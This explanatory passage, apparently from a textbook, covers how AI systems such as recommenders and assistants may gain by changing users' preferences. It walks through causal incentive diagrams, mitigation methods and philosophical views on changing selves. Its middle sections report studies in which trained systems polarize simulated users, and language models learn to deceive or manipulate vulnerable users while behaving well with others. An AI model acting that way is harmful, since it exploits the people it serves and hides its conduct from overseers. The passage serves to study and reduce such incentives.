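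However, knowledge of cities doesn't explain why the value of a beach trip in the table also falls, from 76 to 28, when Alice becomes a culture type. The analyst would have to add another stock, such as a capacity to enjoy beaches that shrinks with each city trip. With enough invented stocks, an analyst could redescribe any change of taste in this way. In a reply to Stigler and Becker that shares their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Callahan (2001) objects that they have defined changes in taste out of existence by renaming them changes in "consumption capital".

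Callahan has a good objection to the claim that tastes never change, but it is weaker against Stigler and Becker's stated aim. They admit that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. In an influence diagram, the relabelling does not change the calculation. If past choices and events determine Alice's type, the analyst can always remove the type and write her utility as a fixed function of her history.

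People who limit their own choices are better evidence against stable tastes. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, accepts that the theory explains some aspects of addiction, but argues that it fails to explain why addicts, and people who fear becoming addicts, deliberately reduce their options. A person with one lifelong utility function who foresees the consequences of her choices doesn't need protection from herself.

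The disagreement affects what others should do for the person. Stigler and Becker say that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm would be worse off if somebody had prevented the use. Yuengert replies that models of internal conflict can justify limiting access to addictive goods, which the stable-tastes model can't. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to book her one city trip and then refuse any later request for another. If her underlying tastes are stable, her request to refuse is pointless and following it could only harm her. If she is right that the trip will change what she wants, following that request is worth 30 points by her present standard, but she will later ask the assistant to ignore it.

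## When a system gains by changing its user's preferences

In the examples so far, a city trip changed Alice as a by-product of a booking. An assistant might also change her because this raises its own score. Suppose it books ten trips, each with the usual 70% chance of sun, and its score is the sum of her utilities from the trips, each measured by her type at the time. She starts as an outdoor type, and a city trip would permanently turn her into a culture type. Ten beach trips score 10 × 76 = 760. Ten city trips score 50 for the first and 80 for each of the other nine, a total of 770. The assistant therefore books the city every time, although those trips are worth only 500 by Alice's original preferences.

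Nobody told the assistant to change Alice's preferences. With seven trips or fewer, it would have left them unchanged, because the beach would have scored higher. A diagram can help a designer spot such an incentive before training the system.

### From choosing to predicting

Decision analysts use influence diagrams to work out what someone should do. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at several universities and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began using them to predict what a trained system will do. If training pushes a system towards the policy with the highest score, the diagram's solution is a forecast of the system's behaviour. The forecast doesn't depend on how the system works inside, but it assumes the system is capable enough to find a good policy.

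*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) asks which variables a system would gain from observing, which is a question about the value of information, and which it would gain from controlling. It defines an "intervention incentive", which a system has on any variable it would gain from setting if it had the power to do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that this definition is too broad. A chess program would have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. The 2020 paper therefore counts only variables that the system's decision can affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which merged this work, calls the narrower concept an "instrumental control incentive".

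### Interventions and causal diagrams

The definition relies on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. In an earlier example, learning that Alice last went to a beach raised the probability that she is an outdoor type from 0.6 to 0.8. But if she went only because she won the trip in a raffle, and the trip didn't change her, the probability stays at 0.6.

The raffle is an intervention, written do(Last holiday = beach), because it sets a variable from outside, regardless of the variable's usual causes. To calculate its effects, the analyst deletes every arrow into Last holiday, fixes its value at beach, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

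An ordinary influence diagram can get this wrong. If an analyst drew the arrow from Last holiday to θ instead of from θ to Last holiday, Bayes' rule would still give the same probabilities after any observation. But deleting the arrows into Last holiday would leave its link to θ in place, so the diagram would give 0.8 for the raffle too. A causal influence diagram avoids this by requiring every arrow between variables to run from cause to effect, so that an intervention on a variable can affect its descendants but not its ancestors.

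To define incentives, Everitt and colleagues add more detail and call the result a structural causal influence model. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram
- a background variable for each node, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out
- a function for each node except the decision, which calculates the node's value from its parents and its background variable
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of each other

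All the randomness is in the background variables. For example, Weather could have a ten-sided die as its background variable and a function that returns sun for any roll up to seven. The decision has no function until somebody chooses a policy, which then serves as its function. An intervention do(X = x) replaces X's function with the constant x.

The functions let an analyst ask what would have happened to the same person, under the same chance events, after a different choice. The analyst can also isolate the effect that a choice has through one path. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. The analyst can calculate what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as if it were online.

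### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a program that chooses which posts to show someone on a website. The designers want it to suit the user's interests and so earn clicks, but they don't want it to use polarizing posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The diagram has five nodes:

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | Nothing |
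| Model of the user | Chance | Original opinions |
| Posts | Decision | Model of the user |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | Original opinions, posts |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts, influenced opinions |

The program chooses the posts using only its model of the user. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, because posts can change what interests them. The indirect path has the same structure as the path from Alice's first trip, through her later type, to the score for her later trips.

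An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists if it would matter to the system's utility that its decision affects X. Let U be the total utility, and let U with the subscript X_d be the utility when the system follows its policy but X takes the value it would have had under another decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some such d:

E[U_{X_d} | pa(D)] ≠ E[U | pa(D)]

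Here pa(D) is what the system knows when it decides. The definition covers one decision, so for Alice's ten trips the analyst must first choose a rule for the later bookings. Suppose the assistant will book each later trip to suit her type at the time. The best first booking is then City, for a total of 770. If Alice went to the city but kept the type she would have had after a beach trip, the total would be 50 + 9 × 76 = 734. These totals differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her type. Changing her type gains it 36 points, more than the 26 it loses on the first trip.

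The incentive also exists when there are only two trips. The best plan is two beach trips, worth 152 points. If Alice went to the beach first but became a culture type anyway, the total would be 76 + 80 = 156. The assistant would gain 4 points from the change but lose 26 by causing it, so it doesn't change her type. An instrumental control incentive therefore doesn't imply that the best policy changes the user.

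### Finding the incentive in the graph

An analyst can check for a possible incentive without any numbers. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommendation diagram, such a path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The program might also do better if it could choose the user's original opinions, but no path leads from the posts to them.

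This criterion, like the one for nonrequisite observations, is sound and complete. It is sound because a missing path makes the two expectations above equal, which rules out the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision doesn't affect X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect the utility.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a simple model that produces the incentive wherever there is a path. Every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and every node off the path is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the system should choose 1. But if X took the value it would have under a decision of 0, the utility would be 0. The expected utilities differ, so there is an incentive on X.

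The completeness proof uses numbers chosen to make the path matter, and the real numbers may be quite different. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion can't show how strong an incentive is or which of two is stronger. The analyst also needs to know which variables affect which, because the criterion can miss an incentive if the analyst leaves out an arrow.

Limiting the program's information about preferences to a record of clicks doesn't prevent the problem, as Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) show in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because he saw his friends in the photographs. The program's records of them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.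 Even if the designers never considered preferences, the diagram therefore needs a node for the preferences that the program doesn't record, with an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later preferences and another from those to later clicks.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The designers can change what the program is rewarded for, though they can't stop posts from affecting opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, an arrow from this model to the utility node replaces the one from the influenced opinions. No path then leads from the posts through the influenced opinions to the utility, so the program has no incentive to change the user's opinions. It still has a reason to choose posts that the user would have liked before their opinions changed.

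For Alice, this means scoring all ten trips by the outdoor numbers. Ten beach trips still score 760, but ten city trips now score 500, so the assistant books the beach trips. People can object to judging her whole future by her initial preferences, but the proposal removes the assistant's reason to change them.

Scoring trips by Alice's original outdoor preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will stay the same. Suppose rain is certain on the first trip. City is then worth 50 and Beach 20 by the outdoor numbers, so the assistant books City and Alice becomes a culture type, even though the assistant gains nothing from the change. It then keeps booking beach trips, which it scores at 76 each but she now values at 28.

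The proposal also fails if the predictions include the system's influence on the user. Suppose the assistant's predictor learned from earlier clients who took several trips each. The outdoor types among them rated their first city trip 50 and their second 80, because the first had changed their preferences. The predictor therefore predicts a rating of 80 for any city trip that follows another, so ten city trips score 770 again. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues say that the model must predict what the original user would click on, for instance by estimating the clicks each post would get if the program offered it alone. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data from people who saw only one post each. For Alice, the designers could train the predictor only on clients' first trips.

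### A doubt about the diagrams

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the recommendation diagram can't show whether the designers took this precaution. The nodes and arrows are the same whether or not the model of the user includes the influence.

Kenton and colleagues tell the two cases apart by asking how the system would change if people reacted differently to posts. Their diagrams give each variable a second node for the rule that determines it. One of these nodes holds the rule by which posts influence opinions, another holds the rule for calculating predicted clicks, and a third holds the program's policy. If the designers trained the predictor on past users' clicks, as is common, a change in how posts influence people would change the data, then the predictions, and finally the policy, so the diagram has a path from the rule for influence to the policy.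 They interpret this path as a sign that the program influences its user in a goal-directed way, because it adapts its behaviour to the effect its posts have on people.

They conclude that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". The criticism is fair, but it concerns the choice of diagram. The theorem still holds for any diagram whose functions are fixed, and the extra nodes show which of those functions depend on human reactions. An analyst who finds no path from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility also has to ask where the utility function came from.

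A designer with a simulator can run the test directly by training the program once with users whom posts can influence and once with users whom they can't, then comparing the policies. The designer has to repeat the training because a finished program usually can't adapt to the new conditions. Kasirzadeh and Evans use almost the same comparison to define when a program "exploits" what they call user tampering. A program does this if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

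### Leaving one path out of the score

A frozen model of the user also goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics through their friends, a program that relies on the old model will keep showing them too little of it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method that can allow for such changes.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy for deliberate action to harm it. A person's preferences are their main example. The designers then score the program only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part:

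1. Choose a default action, such as a random recommendation.
2. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. Score each possible action as if the preferences had developed that way, whatever the action would really do to them.

The score of an action a is the expected value of U(a, Z_ā), where Z is the delicate part and Z_ā is the value Z would have had after the default action ā. If the default for Alice's first booking is a beach trip, Beach scores 760. City scores 50 + 9 × 76 = 734, because the calculation treats her as an outdoor type on the later trips, so the assistant books Beach.

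Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate Z_ā. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A simpler way is to use a rule for how preferences usually develop without the program's influence. The simplest is to assume that preferences don't change, which is the same as using a frozen model of the user. The first two can account for people who develop new interests on their own.

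A program with this kind of score has no reason to change the user's preferences, but it doesn't try to keep them constant either. In a small test, a simulated agent can take a long path to an ice cream and earn 1 point, or a short path and earn 10. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while an agent scored as if the person stayed put takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the now-clear short path. Similarly, an assistant scored this way would start booking cities if Alice became a culture type without its help.

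Step 2 is the weak point. These scores combine what a person does after one action with the preferences they would have had after another, so experiments can't determine them without further assumptions, except for effects that take a single time step. A simulator can supply both the behavior and the preferences, but the accuracy of the scores then depends on how well it models people.

The method also keeps the user safe only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in the posts that would radicalize them. A program with no incentive to change this user's opinions would still show those posts.

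### Systems that find the strategy

The criterion shows that a recommender could gain by changing its user's preferences, but training might not produce that strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated news service that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The service earns a point for each click and can't observe the user's preferences. They simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others.

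In this simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the limit, showing those first, followed by 22 left-wing articles, would get an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

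Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the service with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action by trial and error. They chose a basic version that provably approaches the best policy, then ran 10,000 test episodes for each user. The service exploited the opportunity with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks, but the left-wing articles it showed later did better.

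The experiment shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy without a model of preferences or a description of the strategy. It can't show how often this happens on real websites, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their users. They based the effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

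Language models can find similar strategies when users' approval is the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such behaviour could easily be missed in an average over all users. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings, but in others made the manipulation subtler.

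### Reducing the shift

Farquhar and colleagues tested their scores on an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click come back more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. A population of small neural networks makes the recommendations. Every ten steps, the networks with the best scores replace those with the worst, which favours networks that make their users easier to predict.

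The simulation ran for 2,000 steps, with 100 random starts. All three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, and the simulated trusted policy did slightly better than the other two. The three methods added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift never stopped, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation repetition strengthens their interest whether or not the recommender gains from it.

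The two news simulations make nearly opposite assumptions about how articles change people's preferences. In one, an article makes the user like that kind of article more, while in the other, an article from the opposing side strengthens the user's attachment to their own side. Designers who don't know which assumption is closer to the truth can't tell which recommendations would have harmless side effects, so they need evidence about how their own users change.

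In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using records of what users saw and chose to estimate how a recommender changes their preferences. They train a neural network on these records to infer each user's changing preferences, then use it to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender before its release. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but the network learns from the data how preferences change.

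Designers also have to decide which changes are worrying. Carroll and colleagues compare the user's simulated preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those the user would have developed after random recommendations. They call changes under random recommendations "natural", though they present them only as a rough substitute for what would happen without a recommender. To penalize unwanted shifts, they calculate how much the user would value the chosen items under each of these two reference sets of preferences and add both values to the recommender's reward.

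They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Each user saw ten rounds of recommendations and tended to drift towards preferences that the recommender could satisfy more easily. The short-term recommenders maximized the immediate reward and the long-term ones maximized the total:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
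|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored highest under users' current preferences, but only after changing those preferences so much that its choices had no value under the initial ones. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less, so making a system short-sighted reduces the effect without removing it.

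The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the value by current preferences fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that a commercial website would probably consider large. The gains in the other two columns are less surprising than they look, because the penalized recommender was designed to maximize those columns.

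In a harder test, where the designers don't know the users' true preferences, Carroll and colleagues trained another pair of recommenders using only the learned model of users. Measured by the true preferences, the sum of the three values was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. These put the two recommenders in the right order, but the estimate for the worse one was more than twice the true value. Designers could therefore use such estimates to choose between recommenders, but not to show that one is safe.

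Unlike a path-specific score, the penalty also leaves in place the path from the recommendations through the user's preferences to the reward, and it rewards the recommender for keeping those preferences near the reference points. Carroll and colleagues combine several measures partly to avoid a system that actively keeps people's preferences static. A path-specific score is safer in this respect for a user who would benefit from a new interest, because the system gains nothing by preventing the change.

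### Clicks, approval and lasting change

The experiments measured different things, and only two of them measured preferences directly:

| Experiment | Main measurement | Evidence of changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Recommendations and clicks | Indirect, through a built-in rule about polarization |
| Williams, Carroll and colleagues | Users' approval and the model's behaviour | None needed for a good rating |
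| Farquhar and colleagues | Distance between initial and current preferences | Direct, over 2,000 steps |
| Carroll and colleagues | Value of the chosen items by three sets of preferences | Direct, over ten rounds |

A person can click more or give better ratings without any change in her preferences. If the assistant lies to Alice about the weather, she may give it a good rating and book a beach trip, but her preferences are the same as before. The path to the assistant's reward then runs through her beliefs about the world. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs one node for her beliefs and another for her preferences.

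All these users were simulated, so even measuring their preferences directly can't show whether a change in a real person would last. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to online content affected real people's moods, beliefs or preferences, but wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence real recommenders have on preferences. A direct test would randomly assign people to a recommender that maximizes long-term clicks or to one with a path-specific score. Researchers would ask participants about their preferences before the experiment, at the end, and some months after they stopped using the recommenders. If the two groups' preferences differed at the end but not months later, the recommender's effect on what people wanted would have been temporary.

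## Which preferences to serve when they change

Measuring how a recommender changes people's preferences doesn't settle whether it should serve the old preferences or the new ones. Alice's assistant has to choose between them whenever it plans several trips, because one city trip would permanently change her from an outdoor type to a culture type.

### A decision process with changing rewards

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice in AI, the current state and the action determine the probabilities for the next state, and one reward function scores every step. The model of changing preferences by Carroll and colleagues extends this to a dynamic-reward MDP, which has five parts:

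- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of values that θ can take
- a set A of actions
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) for the next state and the next θ
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ

It matches the influence diagram with an arrow from each trip to Alice's next type, but it has no rule for which reward function scores which step. Every R_θ scores every step, including steps the person takes when they have a different θ. A city trip is worth 50 under R_O and 80 under R_C, whatever type Alice is when she travels.

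A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ over all steps. Alice's problem is normatively ambiguous even for a single trip, because no booking is optimal with respect to both of her types.

To get a recommendation, the designer has to add a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the complete history of states, types and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can then represent the problem if its state records the whole history and its only reward is U(ξ) at the end. In an influence diagram, a single utility node with all the trips, types and outcomes as parents would represent U(ξ).

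### Why adding θ to the state settles nothing

If θ becomes part of the state, one fixed reward function can cover both types, but the ambiguity remains. Carroll and colleagues explain that such a function could mean two things. It could mean that each step is evaluated by the person's θ when the step begins. That is a substantive choice, because θ may change during the step. For example, Alice's first city trip is worth 50 by her type when she leaves and 80 by her type when she returns. Or the function could leave open which θ counts, and then the designer still has to choose.

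Scoring each trip by Alice's type at the time also ignores what she thinks now about trips she will take as a different type. Such views can be strong. For example, someone can object today to a future in which a system manipulates her and she is happy about it.

### Real-time, initial and final evaluation

Three of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare use Alice's type at different times. For n trips, they are:

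Real-time evaluation: U = Σₜ R(tripₜ; θₜ)

Initial evaluation: U = Σₜ R(tripₜ; θ₁)

Final evaluation: U = Σₜ R(tripₜ; θₙ₊₁)

Here R(trip; θ) is the expected utility of a trip for type θ, and θₙ₊₁ is Alice's type after the last trip. In the diagram, the rules differ only in which of the type nodes has arrows into the utility nodes.

If the assistant always books Beach, Alice remains an outdoor type and all three rules give the same score. If it always books City, they disagree:

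| Trips | Beach every time | City, initial evaluation | City, real-time evaluation | City, final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 7 | 532 | 350 | 530 | 560 |
| 8 | 608 | 400 | 610 | 640 |

Under initial evaluation, the assistant always books Beach. Under real-time evaluation, it switches to City at eight trips, where City scores 610 and Beach scores 608. Under final evaluation, it books City even for a single trip, because Alice will be a culture type when she looks back on it. No mix of beach and city trips beats the better of the two plans under any of the three rules.

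### Why long plans favour changing the user

The switch at eight trips is an instance of a theorem by Carroll and colleagues. They consider problems with two values of θ and no randomness, in which a certain action permanently changes θ. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then for a long enough plan, every policy that is optimal under real-time evaluation makes the change.

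The proof relies on the loss from reaching the new θ being limited, while the gain grows with every further step. For Alice, averaged over the weather, the change loses 30 points once and gains 4 points per trip. After n trips, City therefore leads by 4n − 30 points, which is positive from the eighth trip on.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the person. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before the change, he gives −100 to each step with conspiracy content and 10 to each step without it. After the change, he gives them 100 and −100 respectively. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and influencing him scores 100, even though he was strongly opposed to conspiracy content at the start.

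Final evaluation gives a system even more freedom because it ignores the preferences the person had along the way. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight. But in Bob's case, a single step is enough to make influence the best policy. Carroll and colleagues think final evaluation resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare answers after reading them. This training can reward a chatbot for flattering its readers, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

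### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial evaluation seems safer because later preferences don't affect the score, but the result depends on when the system starts. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he later recovered by chance, the system would still follow his old preferences and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

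Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, and then encourages those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Relearning the preferences from time to time may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has locked in may ask for more of the same.

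Initial evaluation doesn't even guarantee that the person's preferences stay the same. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. By his initial preferences, the assistant should encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

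### Five other rules

Carroll and colleagues also examine rules meant to avoid these results. Several require a default, which is what would happen without the system. Suppose for now that without it, Alice would go to the beach.

*Natural-shift evaluation* scores each trip by the type Alice would have had by then under the default. She would have stayed an outdoor type, so the assistant books Beach. If the default were City, she would have been a culture type from the second trip on, so the assistant would book Beach first and City afterwards. Alice would still be an outdoor type on her second trip, but the assistant would send her to a city because she would have liked it by then under the default.

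*Constrained real-time evaluation* uses the person's current preferences but allows only policies under which those preferences develop as they would have by default. The assistant again books Beach. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

*Myopic evaluation* scores each step separately by the person's current preferences. The assistant books Beach because this score leaves out the later gain from changing Alice. But a myopic system can still do harm. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click and loses the website its readers' trust, a loss that only a longer plan would count. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session and regularly retrains on the results. They show that it approaches the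 best long-term policy if its predictions are accurate enough.

*Privileged evaluation* uses one chosen θ throughout, such as the preferences the person would have with full information and a clear head. The assistant books Beach if the designer chooses O and City if the designer chooses C, so the rule doesn't settle which preferences to serve. Nobody can question an idealised Alice to find out which type she would be.

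The last rule, *ParetoUD*, allows only policies that are at least as good as the default under every θ the person could come to have. Among these, it selects the policies that the assistant can't improve for one θ without making them worse for another. If the default is Beach, each city trip would score 26 points less than the default under the outdoor preferences, so the assistant may only book Beach. If the default is City, each beach trip would score 52 points less under the culture preferences, so it may only book City.

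If the default were staying at home, worth 10 to both types, every sequence of beach and city trips would satisfy the rule, so it couldn't be used to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Everyone this person could become agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows the assistant to push the person toward either career.

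| Rule | Bookings for Alice, with Beach as the default |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Beach for up to seven trips, City from eight |
| Final | City |
| Initial | Beach |
| Natural-shift | Beach |
| Constrained real-time | Beach |
| Myopic | Beach |
| Privileged | Beach or City, depending on the chosen type |
| ParetoUD | Beach |

The agreement on Beach is weaker support than it looks. Alice starts as an outdoor type and Beach is the default, so most of the rules favour her existing preferences in some way.

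### How much depends on the scale

Real-time and final evaluation add or compare points from different types, so they need a common scale, which answers about gambles can't provide. If the analyst halves the culture numbers, always booking City scores 50 + 40(n − 1) under real-time evaluation and 40n under final evaluation. Both scores are below Beach's 76n for any number of trips, so the recommendation no longer switches to City under either evaluation. Any reduction of more than 5% would have the same effect, because City would then be worth less to culture Alice than Beach is to outdoor Alice.

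The zero point now matters too. When the booking couldn't change Alice's type, adding a constant to one type's numbers didn't affect which booking was best. But here, adding 10 to both culture numbers makes real-time evaluation switch to City at three trips, by 230 to 228. If the analyst subtracts 10 instead, real-time evaluation never switches.

A common scale can even lead to a choice that both types oppose. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a person initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After influence, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Inaction then restores their original preferences. Both sets of preferences favour inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction scores 15, while choosing influence twice and then inaction scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time evaluation therefore recommends a policy that the person opposes both before and after the change.

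Real-time evaluation needs a common scale for the numbers of different types. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who hates the change can't settle the scale by giving the change a lower number, because the changed person could then raise his own numbers in reply, and this could continue without end. Initial evaluation and ParetoUD avoid the problem because they compare two policies only by the same type's numbers. An analyst who uses real-time evaluation but can't defend a common scale should therefore not rely on a close result like 610 to 608.

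### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Philosophers discussed these questions long before AI researchers did. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as summarised by Carroll and colleagues, describes a "present-aim theory", on which a person should act on her current aims and give no special weight to her future ones. This is close to initial evaluation, except that she applies it afresh each time she chooses. If rain sent outdoor Alice to a city and she became a culture type, she would keep booking cities under this theory, while an assistant that used initial evaluation would book beaches.

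The self-interest theory, which Parfit also discusses, holds that a person should do what is best for her in the long run, even against her present desires. Carroll and colleagues could not match it to a single formula, because it doesn't specify whose standard determines what is best. For Alice's ten trips, "best in the long run" could mean the beach, which scores 760 points by her present standard, or the city, which scores 800 by her later one. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit thought that nobody could judge a life from outside time, since every evaluation comes from a particular moment in it.

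The present-aim theory has a difficulty with binding decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. According to the present-aim theory, he should sign, and his later preference has no weight even though the agreement will still bind him then.

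L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values, and the person can't know beforehand what they will be worth to her. Paul argues that people can't choose such experiences rationally, at least by the usual standards of decision theory. If Alice has never been to a city, she can't fill in the culture row of the table by imagining the trip.

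Pettigrew answers with what he calls fine-graining, in which the decision maker includes the unknown utilities in her description of the possible states and gives them probabilities, just as the assistant did when it used earlier clients to estimate θ. Paul objects that such a choice isn't authentic, because it relies on how other people turned out instead of on the chooser's own view of her future. This objection is serious for someone deciding whether to have a child, but it has less force for an assistant, which has to rely on outside evidence about Alice anyway. Fine-graining only deals with ignorance of the utilities, however, and Alice would still have to decide which row of the table to use even if she knew every number in it.

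In 2019 Paul and Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are attempts to steer a choice without forcing it. According to Carroll and colleagues, the test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. This can exclude very little, since Alice would approve of either nudge afterwards: she is a culture type after a nudge towards the city and an outdoor type after a nudge towards the beach. In 2022 Pettigrew suggested that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. The city nudge then fails, because Alice is an outdoor type beforehand and opposes it. Carroll and colleagues present the first requirement of ParetoUD as a more general version of this test.

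### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends but knew that, as a parent, he might value time with the child more. He describes himself in a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, as a collective of selves that has to make one decision for all of them.

Pettigrew rejects judging each moment only by the values held at that moment, which is roughly real-time evaluation. One of his examples is a novelist who badly wants to have written a book but will stop caring about it by the time it is finished. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet it isn't irrational for her to write. Another is Aneri, who would find working as a conservation officer fairly satisfying. If she joined the police instead, she would come to value conformity, and the job would then suit her very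 slightly better than conservation work would have. Pettigrew thinks a rule that obliges her to join the police gives too little weight to what she values now. The same objection applies to an assistant that changes Alice's type for a gain of 2 points in 608.

But if only present values counted, he argues, people could never rationally outgrow them. His solution is to give every self some weight. The value of an option a is:

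V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ(a, s)

The probabilities P are the decision maker's current ones, because her current beliefs should reflect what she has learned and expects to learn. The function uᵢ gives the utility of the whole outcome for self i, who may be past, present or future. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and may differ between states.

Suppose Alice has one self for each trip and gives her present self weight w. If she always goes to the beach, all her selves are outdoor types and value each trip at 76. If she always goes to the city, her present self values each trip at 50 and her later selves value it at 80, for a weighted average of 80 − 30w. City is better only if w is below 2/15, or about 13%. If all n selves have equal weight, w is 1/n, so City is better from eight trips on, the same as under real-time evaluation. If her present self has a fixed weight of 20%, Beach is better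 however many trips she takes.

Past selves can matter as well. Suppose that Alice was a culture type until last year and has one trip to book, which won't change her preferences. If only her past and present selves count, she should go to the city when her past self has a weight of more than one third. This is the same threshold the assistant found when it didn't know her type, because the weights enter the formula as the probabilities did. But while evidence can correct a probability, no observation of Alice could reveal how much weight her past self should have.

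Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but they doubt that people can set the weights sensibly over several decisions. If Alice revises the weights at each step, she may abandon her own plan, as in Strotz's account of inconsistency. If there are three trips and rain is certain on the first, she does so even when she gives only 80% of the weight to her present self each time and divides the rest between her later selves.

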